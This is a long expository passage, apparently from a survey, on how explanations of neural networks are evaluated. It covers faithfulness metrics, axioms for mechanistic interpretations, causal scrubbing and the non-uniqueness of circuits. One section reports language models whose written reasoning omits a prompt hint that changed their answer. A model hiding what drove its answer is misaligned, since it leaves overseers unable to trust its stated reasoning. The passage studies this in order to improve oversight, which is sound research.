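Interest in faithfulness scores grew partly because explanation methods disagree with one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21 of 25 data scientists said in interviews that they had often seen methods conflict over the same prediction. The paper also compares six methods on four datasets. On news articles, for most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the 11 top-ranked words matched in both word and position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when compared by image region, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, was 0.001. In 86 percent of responses to an online study, participants either resolved such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to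 resolve them.

A reliable score would settle these conflicts, but in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) had already found reasons to doubt that one existed. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and used 10,000 test images to score four attribution methods and an edge detector that doesn't use the model. SHAP and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input did best when they replaced the pixels ranked most relevant first, but worst when they replaced those ranked least relevant first. In the second test, the edge detector scored among the best.

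The scores were also unreliable from image to image. The best result was 0.48 on a scale where 1 means that every image yields the same ranking of methods and 0 means chance. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Two versions of the same score, one replacing pixels with the average colour and the other with random colours, correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one model on one task, which cannot establish how common such problems are.

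The edge detector does well when the least relevant pixels are removed first because it gives low relevance to large blocks of plain colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs. Its map may therefore be right about which pixels the classifier can do without, even if it was made without using the classifier. But replacing pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast without erasing it. Removing the most relevant pixels first therefore understates how much the edges matter, and this measurement error explains part of the conflict between the rankings.

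In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model and a small neural network on each of five tabular datasets. They produced 39 sets of explanations for each network by varying the method and baseline and adding random explanations. Three scores ranked these sets with little consensus. The researchers also took correct explanations and reassigned a growing share of them to the wrong cases, which should make a valid score get steadily worse. PGI failed this test, and the only score that passed measures how quickly the model's performance falls as features are disturbed in order of importance.

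On a spam dataset, PGI scored random explanations above one set of real ones under one type of noise, which is plainly a failure of measurement. The top-ranked explanation also changed with the number of features that received noise. Integrated gradients ranked first with one baseline for up to 11 features, with another for 12 to 41, and with a third beyond that. These changes could reflect a legitimate difference in specification, since a claim about the ten most important features differs from a claim about the fifty most important. But PGI is weak evidence for this because it can rank random explanations above real ones.

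### Unnatural inputs

The most general objection to these scores is that deleting features produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that the model's response to such inputs partly reflects its default tendencies and its random initial weights. A sufficiency score based on three isolated words may therefore reveal little about how the model used those words in the full sentence.

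Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, offer the best evidence that better measurement can remove a reversal. They analysed tests that blank out the pixels an attribution ranks as most important and train a new classifier on the altered pictures. The attribution scores well if the new classifier's accuracy falls. This can penalise a good attribution when, for example, the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution marks the object, so the blank patch shows where the object was. The new classifier can learn to read the answer from the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the attribution gets a bad score.

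Their remedy fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the patch hard to detect. Without it, the ranking of integrated gradients and two smoothed variants depended on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first. With it, the rankings were consistent. In the terms used by Shanklin and colleagues, the two removal orders test different specifications, dependence and retained support. Because the rankings became consistent while the specifications still differed, a reversal alone does not show that the specifications are responsible.

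Agreement in one experiment also does not make the two claims equivalent. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes two attributions for a picture of a ship, one covering its whole outline and the other a little of every part of the picture. Deleting the outline hurts the classifier's performance most, but keeping a little of every part helps it most, so opposite rankings are justified. The same pattern occurs with words A, B and C, and no method of filling gaps would remove it.

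Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the treatment of missing features is part of the specification or part of the measurement. It seems to depend on the claim being made. If a lender means "compared with an approved applicant", that applicant's values are part of the specification. If the lender only wants to know what happens without a feature, the replacement value is part of the measurement, and a bad choice is an error.

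Comparisons between models can mislead even when the specification is fixed. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest values AOPC can take depend on the model. A score of 0.4 for one model and 0.3 for another therefore does not establish that the first has more faithful explanations. Rescaling by each model's limits solves this but takes considerable computation.

### Language models

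Researchers still apply sufficiency and comprehensiveness to language models, but they can define these measures differently. For short texts, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) masks the top one to five tokens (words or pieces of words) and measures the change in the logarithm of the answer's probability. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10 to 50 percent of tokens, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

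Much recent work concerns a different type of explanation, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which 12 models switched to a wrong answer after a hint in the prompt. A case counted as faithful if the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgment in 74.4 percent of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the remaining cases raised the figure to 82.6 percent, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7 percent. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first under the search and panel but seventh under Claude.

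Young attributes the gap to a difference in what is being measured, since mentioning a hint is easier than presenting it as a reason for the answer. The results for hints that appeal to someone's opinion fit this explanation well. In 883 of 2,034 such cases, only the search and panel found the reasoning faithful, and in 2 cases only Claude did. Random error would have been more evenly spread. However, for hints hidden in metadata, Claude alone found the reasoning faithful in 297 cases, and the search and panel alone did in 151. A stricter standard cannot explain why Claude found the reasoning faithful more often there, so some of the disagreement is probably error.

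Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared several scores with an outside standard, the judgments of four language models on whether a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. By that standard, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3 percent. Most of the scores also ranked Qwen higher, but one ranked DeepSeek higher. That score measures how much the probabilities of a model's answers shift when its access to its written reasoning is blocked. Jia and colleagues conclude that the score is biased. They may be right, but a model can acknowledge a hint in reasoning that it does not need for its answer, and they themselves treat whether a model needs its reasoning as logically separate from how much the reasoning reveals.

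Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid this difficulty by editing models to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not. On four tasks, every score they tested often did no better than chance at identifying the faithful explanation. This is the strongest evidence that the scores measure faithfulness badly, because the edit determines the correct answer without relying on another score.

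In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two scores for explanations written by language models gave opposite results on 36 to 54 percent of cases from a question-answering dataset, depending on the model. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three measures of how much an intervention changed a model's output had correlations of at least 0.67. We should expect closer agreement there, because the three measures differ only in how the change is judged and so share most of a specification.

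An auditor with conflicting scores should first test them on cases where the right answer is known, such as shuffled explanations or edited models. A score that fails these tests needs repair or replacement, whatever claim it was meant to test. If two scores pass and still disagree about a bank's explanations for a refusal, more validation will not resolve the disagreement. The auditor then has to decide whether the bank is claiming that the stated reasons were enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on them.

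## Proposed axioms for a valid mechanistic interpretation

The faithfulness scores in the last section are based on how the model responds to altered inputs, so they cannot test claims about the steps inside the network. Mechanistic interpretations make such claims, which researchers have mostly checked with tests of their own choosing. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms that any valid interpretation should satisfy.

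### Two programs and the maps between them

Palumbo and colleagues treat the network as a program that runs components, such as layers or blocks, in sequence. The interpretation is a second, human-readable program with the same number of steps. The network's components pass lists of real numbers, called activations, while the interpretation's steps pass symbols such as "true" or "false". After each step i, an abstraction map αᵢ translates the network's activations into symbols, and a concretization map γᵢ translates symbols into activations. Both kinds of map come from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs by running simplified versions of them.

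In the XOR network, for example, the interpretation's first step determines whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The map α₁ would read these two answers off the hidden units, and γ₁ would set the hidden units to values that represent a given pair of answers.

Let t be the network and Tᵢ(x) its activations after the first i components have processed the input x. Let Rᵢ be the rest of the network after component i. For the interpretation, hᵢ is step i alone and Hᵢ is the first i steps run in sequence, starting from the translated input α₀(x). At every step i, each of these equations must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for an input drawn at random from a chosen distribution:

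| Axiom | Equation | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(α₀(x)) | Run both programs from the input up to step i. They reach the same intermediate result. |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) | Give step i of the interpretation what the network actually had at that point. It produces the network's next result. |
| Prefix replaceability | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(α₀(x)))) | Replace the network's first i components with the interpretation's first i steps. The final output stays the same. |
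| Component replaceability | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) | Replace only component i. The final output stays the same. |

The two kinds of axiom rule out different mistakes. A network's hidden units might record whether both inputs are 1 even though no later layer uses this information. An interpretation that used this information to compute the output could pass the equivalence axioms but would fail when its steps replaced the network's. Conversely, an interpretation that led the network to the right output through intermediate values the network does not normally have would fail only the equivalence axioms.

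An appendix adds two informal axioms about compiling the interpretation, which means translating it automatically into a neural network. The strong version requires the compiled network to be identical to the one under study, including its weights. The weak version requires only the same architecture and number of parameters. Palumbo and colleagues leave both axioms for future work because they are hard to establish. The weak version would also prove little about the network under study, since it shows only that a network with the same architecture and size could run the algorithm.

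### Checking the axioms by sampling

To estimate ε, the analyst runs both programs on random inputs and counts how often an equation fails. The inputs don't need labels, because the test compares the interpretation with the network rather than with the right answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 percent when n is 1,000 and p is about 0.3 percent. An analyst who finds no failures in 1,000 inputs can therefore report a one-sided 95 percent upper limit of about 0.3 percent. All the error rates that Palumbo and colleagues report are upper limits of this kind.

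Each limit covers one axiom at one step, so an interpretation with three steps needs twelve limits. To be 95 percent confident in all twelve at once, an analyst who finds no failures in 1,000 inputs must raise each limit to about 0.55 percent. The calculation also assumes that the analyst fixes the number of inputs in advance. Sampling until the result looks good can make a limit too low. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with "anytime-valid" evaluation, which stays valid whenever the analyst stops.

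### Why component checks do not replace prefix checks

Under the component axioms, each step starts from the network's real activations, so an error in one step never reaches the next. When people use the interpretation, however, each step takes the previous step's output as its input.

Suppose an interpretation has ten steps, each of which is wrong for at most 2 percent of inputs. The interpretation is right after a step if it was right before that step and the step makes no error. In the worst case the errors fall on different inputs and add up, so component equivalence guarantees only that the total error is at most 20 percent, and with 50 steps it guarantees nothing. If the errors were independent, ten steps would still fail for about 18 percent of inputs.

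Component replaceability does not guarantee even this much without strong extra assumptions, such as that every component of the network is invertible. The interpretation's first step might produce a wrong symbol that, once translated into activations, still leads the network to the right output. This would satisfy component replaceability. But the same symbol could cause an error in the interpretation's own second step, and only the prefix axioms would detect it.

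### Results for a network that solves logic problems

Palumbo and colleagues first tested the axioms on 2-SAT, a logic problem. A 2-SAT formula is a series of clauses such as "x or not y", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The researchers trained a small transformer to classify formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables as satisfiable or not. It classified 99.76 percent of test formulas correctly.

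Their interpretation is that the network uses brute force. Its first block parses the string of symbols into clauses. The second block then tries assignments to the five variables, of which 32 are possible. Only 34 of the 512 neurons in this block's hidden layer affect the answer much, and each tends to respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Finally, the network applies a logical OR, classifying the formula as satisfiable if any of these neurons is active.

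The 34 neurons have two descriptions. The simpler one lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The other gives each neuron a small decision tree, which can include exceptions. For example, one neuron's list contains a single assignment, and its tree adds the exception that the neuron stays inactive if either of two other assignments also satisfies the formula.

| Axiom | Parser | Evaluator (trees / lists) | Final OR (trees / lists) |
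|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% / 30.9% | 1.3% / 0.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% / 30.9% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% / 0.3% | 1.3% / 0.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% / 0.3% | 0.4% |

The axioms rank the two descriptions in opposite orders, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness can for rationales. The trees predict which neurons are active better than the lists do, but the lists are better at preserving the final answer.

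The 18.2 percent failure rate reflects a strict test, which fails if the interpretation is wrong about even one of the 34 neurons. If the errors were independent, an error rate of 0.6 percent per neuron would be enough to produce it. Most of these errors don't affect the final output, because the last step is an OR, which gives the same answer whether two neurons are active or three. The complete interpretation disagrees with the network on at most 1.3 percent of formulas, although the errors of its three components add up to as much as 18.6 percent. Prefix checks can therefore also show that an interpretation is more accurate than the errors of its components suggest.

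Palumbo and colleagues define an interpretation as ε-accurate only if all four axioms hold at every step. By that definition, the error level of the whole interpretation is 18.2 percent with trees and 30.9 percent with lists. They conclude that the interpretation satisfies the axioms, but they set no maximum for ε, and any interpretation satisfies the axioms if ε is large enough.

Some of the figures also depend on how the researchers set up the maps. The parser's near-perfect score depends on counting "x or y" and "y or x" as the same clause, which is reasonable because they mean the same. If the order has to match, the error rises to 84.9 percent. The treatment of neurons is more questionable, because the abstraction map counts a neuron as active above 0.5 but the concretization map sets active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, replacing the first two components changes the network's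 answer for 24.9 percent of formulas with trees and 13.5 percent with lists. The real network sometimes adds up moderate activity from several neurons, so the OR is a simplification, and the good replaceability scores depend partly on activating neurons more strongly than usual.

To show the value of the prefix axioms, they also damaged the interpretation. They gave each clause from the parser a 1 percent chance of being replaced with a random clause, which corrupts about a tenth of all formulas because each has ten clauses. Under the component axioms, equivalence error at the parser rose to 9.4 percent, but the results for later steps did not change. Prefix equivalence error at the last step rose from 1.3 to about 3.2 percent. An analyst who had checked only the components would have known that something was wrong with the parser, but not how much it affected the final answer.

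### Results for modular addition

The second case study tests an interpretation that Neel Nanda and colleagues published in 2023. They had trained a one-block transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. According to their interpretation, the network turns each number into angles at five frequencies, like positions on clock faces with 113 hours, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine. It then adds the angles using trigonometric identities, compares the sum with every possible answer, and picks the best match. Their evidence was similar to what the two component axioms require, but none of it was like what the prefix axioms require.

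Palumbo and colleagues report that the interpretation satisfies all four axioms, with an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the failure rate. That limit corresponds to no failures among roughly 8,900 test inputs.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The axioms require exact equality, but two programs that compute with real numbers will almost never agree to the last decimal, so some rule has to determine which values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues rounded the values for the first step, but for the second they counted two intermediate states as equal if they had the same effect on all later steps of both the network and the interpretation. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the error limit for the equivalence axioms rose from almost zero to 100 percent.

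The looser rule sensibly ignores variation that makes no difference to the answer. But the equivalence axioms were supposed to check the intermediate steps directly, and if "equal" means "equal in effect on the output", they add little to what the replaceability axioms already check. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and infer from the rounding results that the interpretation does not fully capture what the network does.

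### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Two earlier methods also test whether a readable algorithm matches a network. In causal abstraction, the analyst changes an internal state of the network and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results are the same.

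Suppose the input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". In a second input, (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair does not match. The analyst runs the network on both inputs and copies the activations of the units that supposedly hold the result for the first pair from the second run into the first. Neither pair now matches in the algorithm, so it predicts "true". If the network also switches to "true", it passes this test.

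Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to carry out this algorithm. Three possible shapes in each of four positions give 81 inputs, and therefore 6,561 pairs of inputs for swapping a single result. The network gives the predicted output for every pair.

Geiger and colleagues treat this accuracy as a special case of a graded measure. The analyst chooses how to compare states, how often to try each intervention, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. These are almost the same choices that Shanklin and colleagues found inside faithfulness scores for attributions. Geiger and colleagues say the right measure depends on the situation, so causal abstraction provides a common form for criteria but not a single criterion.

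Causal scrubbing, introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing as many activations as the hypothesis allows and measuring whether the network still performs as well on average. In one of the post's examples, the hypothesis is that one part of a network checks whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3. If so, its activation for the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation for (8, 0, 4), because both inputs pass the check. Parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis can take their activations from any input.

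| Method | What it puts into the network | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability axioms | Activations constructed from the interpretation's symbols | Final outputs before and after |
| Equivalence axioms | Nothing | Intermediate results of network and interpretation |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Activations from runs on other inputs | Final output with the algorithm's prediction |
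| Causal scrubbing | Activations from inputs the hypothesis treats as equivalent | Average performance before and after |

Palumbo and colleagues object that, in practice, neither earlier method directly compares intermediate results. This is a fair criticism of interchange intervention accuracy, but the exact version of causal abstraction does require all the corresponding states to match. The earlier methods also have the advantage of using activations that the network itself produced for some input. A concretization map can produce activations that never occur naturally, and the amplified neurons in the 2-SAT network may be an example.

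Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim than the hypothesis makes. It checks whether the network and the hypothesis sort inputs into the same groups, not what the network computes about each group. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on artificial examples with known answers. In one, part of the network computes 1/x for a positive number x, while a false hypothesis says it passes on x itself. Each x has its own value of 1/x, so both descriptions sort the inputs identically. Causal scrubbing therefore accepts both, and interchange intervention accuracy cannot distinguish them either.

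Causal scrubbing can still sometimes tell apart two algorithms with the same outputs. A reader's comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that it can separate the sorting algorithms quicksort and mergesort if the hypothesis spells out the intermediate stages. A vague hypothesis is harder to refute, and one that treats the whole network as a single step passes automatically because it allows no replacements inside the network. The test also uses average performance, so replacements that help on some inputs can hide the damage they do on others.

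### What the axioms leave to the analyst

The four axioms can reject the false hypothesis about x and 1/x only if the analyst restricts the maps. A linear map can turn 1/x into x for at most two values of x, so prefix equivalence fails. An unrestricted map can take the reciprocal, so the false hypothesis passes.

The problem is much more general when the maps are unrestricted. Suppose an interpretation always gives the same output as the network, and the network's activations before the last step still contain all the information in the input. The abstraction map can then recover the input and compute the interpretation's steps from it. The concretization map can compute the final output and return any activations that produce it. All four axioms then hold without error, whatever the interpretation's intermediate steps are. The case studies avoid this by using simple maps, but the axioms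 do not require them, which is one reason a network can have many valid interpretations.

The analyst also chooses how to divide up the network, which inputs to test and how much error to accept. For example, if a bank's model approves 99 percent of applicants, an analyst could treat the whole model as one step and interpret it as "approve everyone". With no intermediate steps to compare, all four axioms require only that the interpretation's outputs agree with the model's. On a random sample of applicants, the interpretation satisfies them with an error of 1 percent. The error would rise to 50 percent on a sample with as many refusals as approvals, and the interpretation doesn't explain why the model refuses anyone.

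Dividing a network is harder when its components run in parallel instead of in sequence. An appendix extends the axioms to such networks, but Palumbo and colleagues point out that a faulty description can go unnoticed when two components do the same job. If the analyst replaces one of them with a faulty description, the network can still give the right output because the other compensates. The analyst would have to replace both at once to catch the fault, but the preliminary axiom that requires replacing components in every combination is impractical to check.

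Finally, the axioms do not define "human-readable". Palumbo and colleagues consider this a subjective question that depends on the field. Without a readability requirement, the network could serve as its own interpretation with no error. Even the 2-SAT interpretation is debatably readable, since it includes 34 separate rules for neurons. Under one of these rules, a neuron is active if a certain assignment satisfies the formula, unless a second assignment also satisfies it and a third does not. A reader can follow each rule, but needs some patience to see that together they describe the brute-force method.

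Palumbo and colleagues call the axioms a minimal set, which they believe is necessary but may not be sufficient in all cases. The bank example suggests that the set is not sufficient unless the analyst's choices are also reasonable. An auditor would need to see those choices along with the error rates.

### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from the problem of choosing between explanations that already seem valid. They consider a mechanistic explanation valid if it concerns the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, traces a causal chain step by step and makes predictions that could turn out false. To compare valid explanations, they use virtues from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and the ability to explain many behaviours with the same parts.

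One of the virtues is being hard to vary. An explanation has it if no small edit would increase the following score:

log(accuracy) − complexity.

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. The score penalizes rescuing an explanation by adding an exception for every failure. It also addresses whether the 2-SAT trees gain enough accuracy over the lists to justify their exceptions, which the axioms leave open. But the answer depends on how the analyst measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that produces it. They note that different measures can rank explanations differently.

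Virtues can also conflict. Researchers commonly require that a circuit behave like the whole network, still do so when they remove the same parts from both, and contain nothing unnecessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that these three criteria are in tension and that no circuit can always meet them all. They recommend looking for the best available trade-off, which is sensible for a researcher, but people can still disagree about which virtue to sacrifice.

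### Proofs of performance

Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2024, called compact proofs. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, a program uses the network's weights and an interpretation to produce a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number. The interpretation is good if this guaranteed minimum is close to the true accuracy and the proof needs little computation.

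Without an interpretation, one can prove a network's accuracy by running it on every possible input. This is easy for modular addition, which has 113 × 113 = 12,769 inputs, but impractical for the 2-SAT network, because ten clauses made from five variables and their negations allow up to 10²⁰ formulas. A correct interpretation should let the proof treat many inputs together. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful interpretations gave tighter guarantees and shorter proofs.

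A compact proof's guarantee does not rely on sampling or on trusting the interpretation, since a false interpretation can make the guarantee weak but not false. In this respect compact proofs are more rigorous than the axioms. However, the proofs establish how well the network performs, and show only indirectly that it works as the interpretation describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

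### From measurements to mechanisms

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions stronger than their evidence. Drawing on the history of neuroscience, they propose five principles, together with a general warning that every finding depends on how one measures it. Researchers should ask:

- whether neurons, circuits or something else are the right things to study
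- whether the network uses the information they found or merely contains it
- what a component does, and not only whether it matters
- how the components depend on one another
- what stays the same in other conditions or in other networks

Experiments on zebra finches show why knowing that a component matters is not enough. When researchers briefly silence one region of the bird's brain, its singing breaks down immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden intervention also disrupted other regions, which made the silenced region seem more important to singing than it was. Language models can behave similarly, since later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a removed part.

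The four axioms cover some of these points. Abstraction maps show what information a network contains, and the replaceability axioms test whether the interpretation's account of that information is enough to preserve the output. But none of the axioms corresponds to the last principle. An interpretation can satisfy them for one network and fail for another trained the same way, so a valid interpretation need not be stable. Hu and colleagues, however, offer no formula or passing score. They intend researchers to work through their principles repeatedly rather than use them as a checklist, and two careful people could apply them to the same interpretation and disagree.

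In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) argue that there is still no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and they ask instead whether two networks share an interpretation. Their method estimates this without anyone writing the interpretation down. It could show that an interpretation of one network should carry over to another, but not that the interpretation was right.

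A more practical criterion is whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour by language models and ran experiments that changed the prompts. AI agents were given tools that read the models' activations and asked to predict the results of these experiments. Their predictions were no better than those of agents that only read the transcripts. The tools may still describe the activations correctly, since the axioms do not require a valid interpretation to be useful for any particular prediction.

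## Many valid mechanisms for one network

The four axioms can show that an interpretation is wrong, but more than one interpretation of the same network may pass. An engineer who finds one that passes does not know how many others would also pass. In very small networks, researchers can count them by checking every candidate.

### Every explanation of a network that computes XOR

Méloux and colleagues made such a check in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They distinguish two ways to search for a mechanistic interpretation. In the "where-then-what" approach, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then ask which algorithm it runs. In the "what-then-where" approach, they start with a candidate algorithm and use causal tests, such as interchange interventions, to look for the parts of the network that carry out its steps.

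In the XOR network, the where-then-what search found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. The network's six hidden units have only 64 subsets, so some of these circuits must use the same units and differ only in their connections. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of a network with four possible inputs.

One circuit can have so many interpretations because the interpreter has to choose which activations count as "true". Suppose a hidden unit adds two binary inputs, giving an activation of 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "at least one input is 1" if activations above 0.5 count as true, and "both inputs are 1" if the threshold is 1.5. Both readings fit the unit's activation on every input, and treating low activations as true gives two more. The choices multiply across units, although each unit's reading has to fit the readings of the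 units that feed it.

The what-then-where search did not give a unique answer either. Two candidate algorithms each fitted the network in more than one place. The search found 159 mappings for them that passed perfectly and were minimal, meaning they used no more of the network than they needed.

The counts grew steeply with the size of the network and fell when Méloux and colleagues trained it on more tasks at once. This is probably because spare units provide other ways to compute the same answer, and additional tasks use those units. Large language models have far more units than these networks but also learn far more tasks, and the experiments do not show which effect is stronger. In a network that classifies digits, a search of only one part found 3,209 valid circuits.

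Most of this evidence comes from tiny networks and Boolean functions. An explanation of XOR has to be correct on only four inputs, and many of the 45,500 explanations might fail if they had to be correct on thousands of inputs. Nobody can repeat the exhaustive search on a large model, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with model size.

### Different circuits in language models

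Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same ambiguity in five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested copying, where if a list of random words contains A B C D and later repeats A B C, the model should predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. To find circuits, they used ACDC, an automatic search that removes a connection whenever doing so hardly changes the output. They ran it three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

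The circuits differed even between runs that used the same band. But circuits found with rare words also worked on common words, and in the four larger models a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Internal states from one band could also replace those from another. To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

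Two different circuits therefore need not be different mechanisms. They may share the connections that contribute most to the network's output and differ in which of several interchangeable connections the search happened to keep. For the same reason, counting 85 circuits in the XOR network probably overstates the disagreement, though interchangeable connections do not explain away the rival algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, much as Caraker and colleagues average attributions over many models.

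They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides the differences. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search had removed. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with a test that kept only the selected connections.

### Any algorithm for any network

In the copying experiments, the rival circuits mostly ran the same computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal tests can also accept entirely different algorithms. Their theorem concerns alignment maps, which are reversible functions that rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, so that some of the coordinates hold a variable from the algorithm. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five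 assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The XOR network shows how the proof works. Suppose a candidate algorithm first computes whether at least one input is 1, which the network may never do. Since the activations identify the input, the map can rewrite them as a pair consisting of the algorithm's yes-or-no result and a label for the input. The input (0, 0) gives "no, 00". A test now replaces "no" with "yes" from another input, and the algorithm predicts an output of 1. No real input produces "yes, 00", so the map can translate it into any unused activations, including some that make the network output 1. If the map chooses activations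 that give the predicted output for every such artificial pair, every swap succeeds.

The experiments also included untrained networks, which violate the theorem's fifth assumption. In one task, the model reads a sentence that introduces two people and ends as one gives something to the other. The model must then name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. When the map was a multilayer neural network, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent on randomly initialized Pythia models. These models cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied the computation they lacked. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

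However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. For the task with two pairs of shapes, the researchers could not train a map for an algorithm that begins by copying the first shape, and accuracy stayed at about 50 percent. They think the map was too small. In the task with names, a map trained on one set of names did badly on a different set. So even when some map would make a false interpretation pass, training may not find it, or the map it finds may fail on new inputs.

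### What a circuit has to include

Causal tests of an algorithm depend on the map, while the usual criteria for a circuit depend on which components researchers remove. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed three such criteria in a study of how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, names the recipient in sentences like those above. Let F(S) be the model's performance when only the components in S work normally, M the whole network, and C the circuit.

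- Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M).
- Circuit completeness requires F(C without K) to be close to F(M without K) for every set K of components in the circuit. This is a property of circuits and has nothing to do with attributions that add up.
- Minimality requires every component v to matter. For some set K of other components in the circuit, removing v as well as K must change performance substantially.

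The criteria give different results when a network has a backup, for example when either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the right answer.

| Circuit | Faithful | Has circuit completeness | Needs each component on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No |

If the circuit consists of A alone, removing A destroys it, while the whole network continues to work through B. Adding B restores circuit completeness, but the circuit then still works if either one is removed. No circuit in this example can pass all three tests in the table: faithfulness, circuit completeness and this strict form of minimality. The example is realistic, because Wang and colleagues found backup components in GPT-2 Small that take over when the main ones fail.

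Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own definition of minimality avoids the conflict. The circuit with both components passes because A matters once B is gone. If we require exact equality, some circuit always meets all three of their criteria. To find one, we start with the whole network, which has circuit completeness, and delete any component that makes no difference whatever else we remove. The remaining circuit still matches the network after every removal, and we repeat the step until each component left matters under some set of removals. Their statement that no circuit can always meet the three criteria therefore holds only for the strict form of minimality.

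The resulting circuit may be far too large to read. We can shorten it by allowing small errors, but these can add up over many deletions. Circuit completeness is also impractical to check in full, since a circuit with 30 components has more than a billion subsets to remove.

### The difficulty of finding a small circuit

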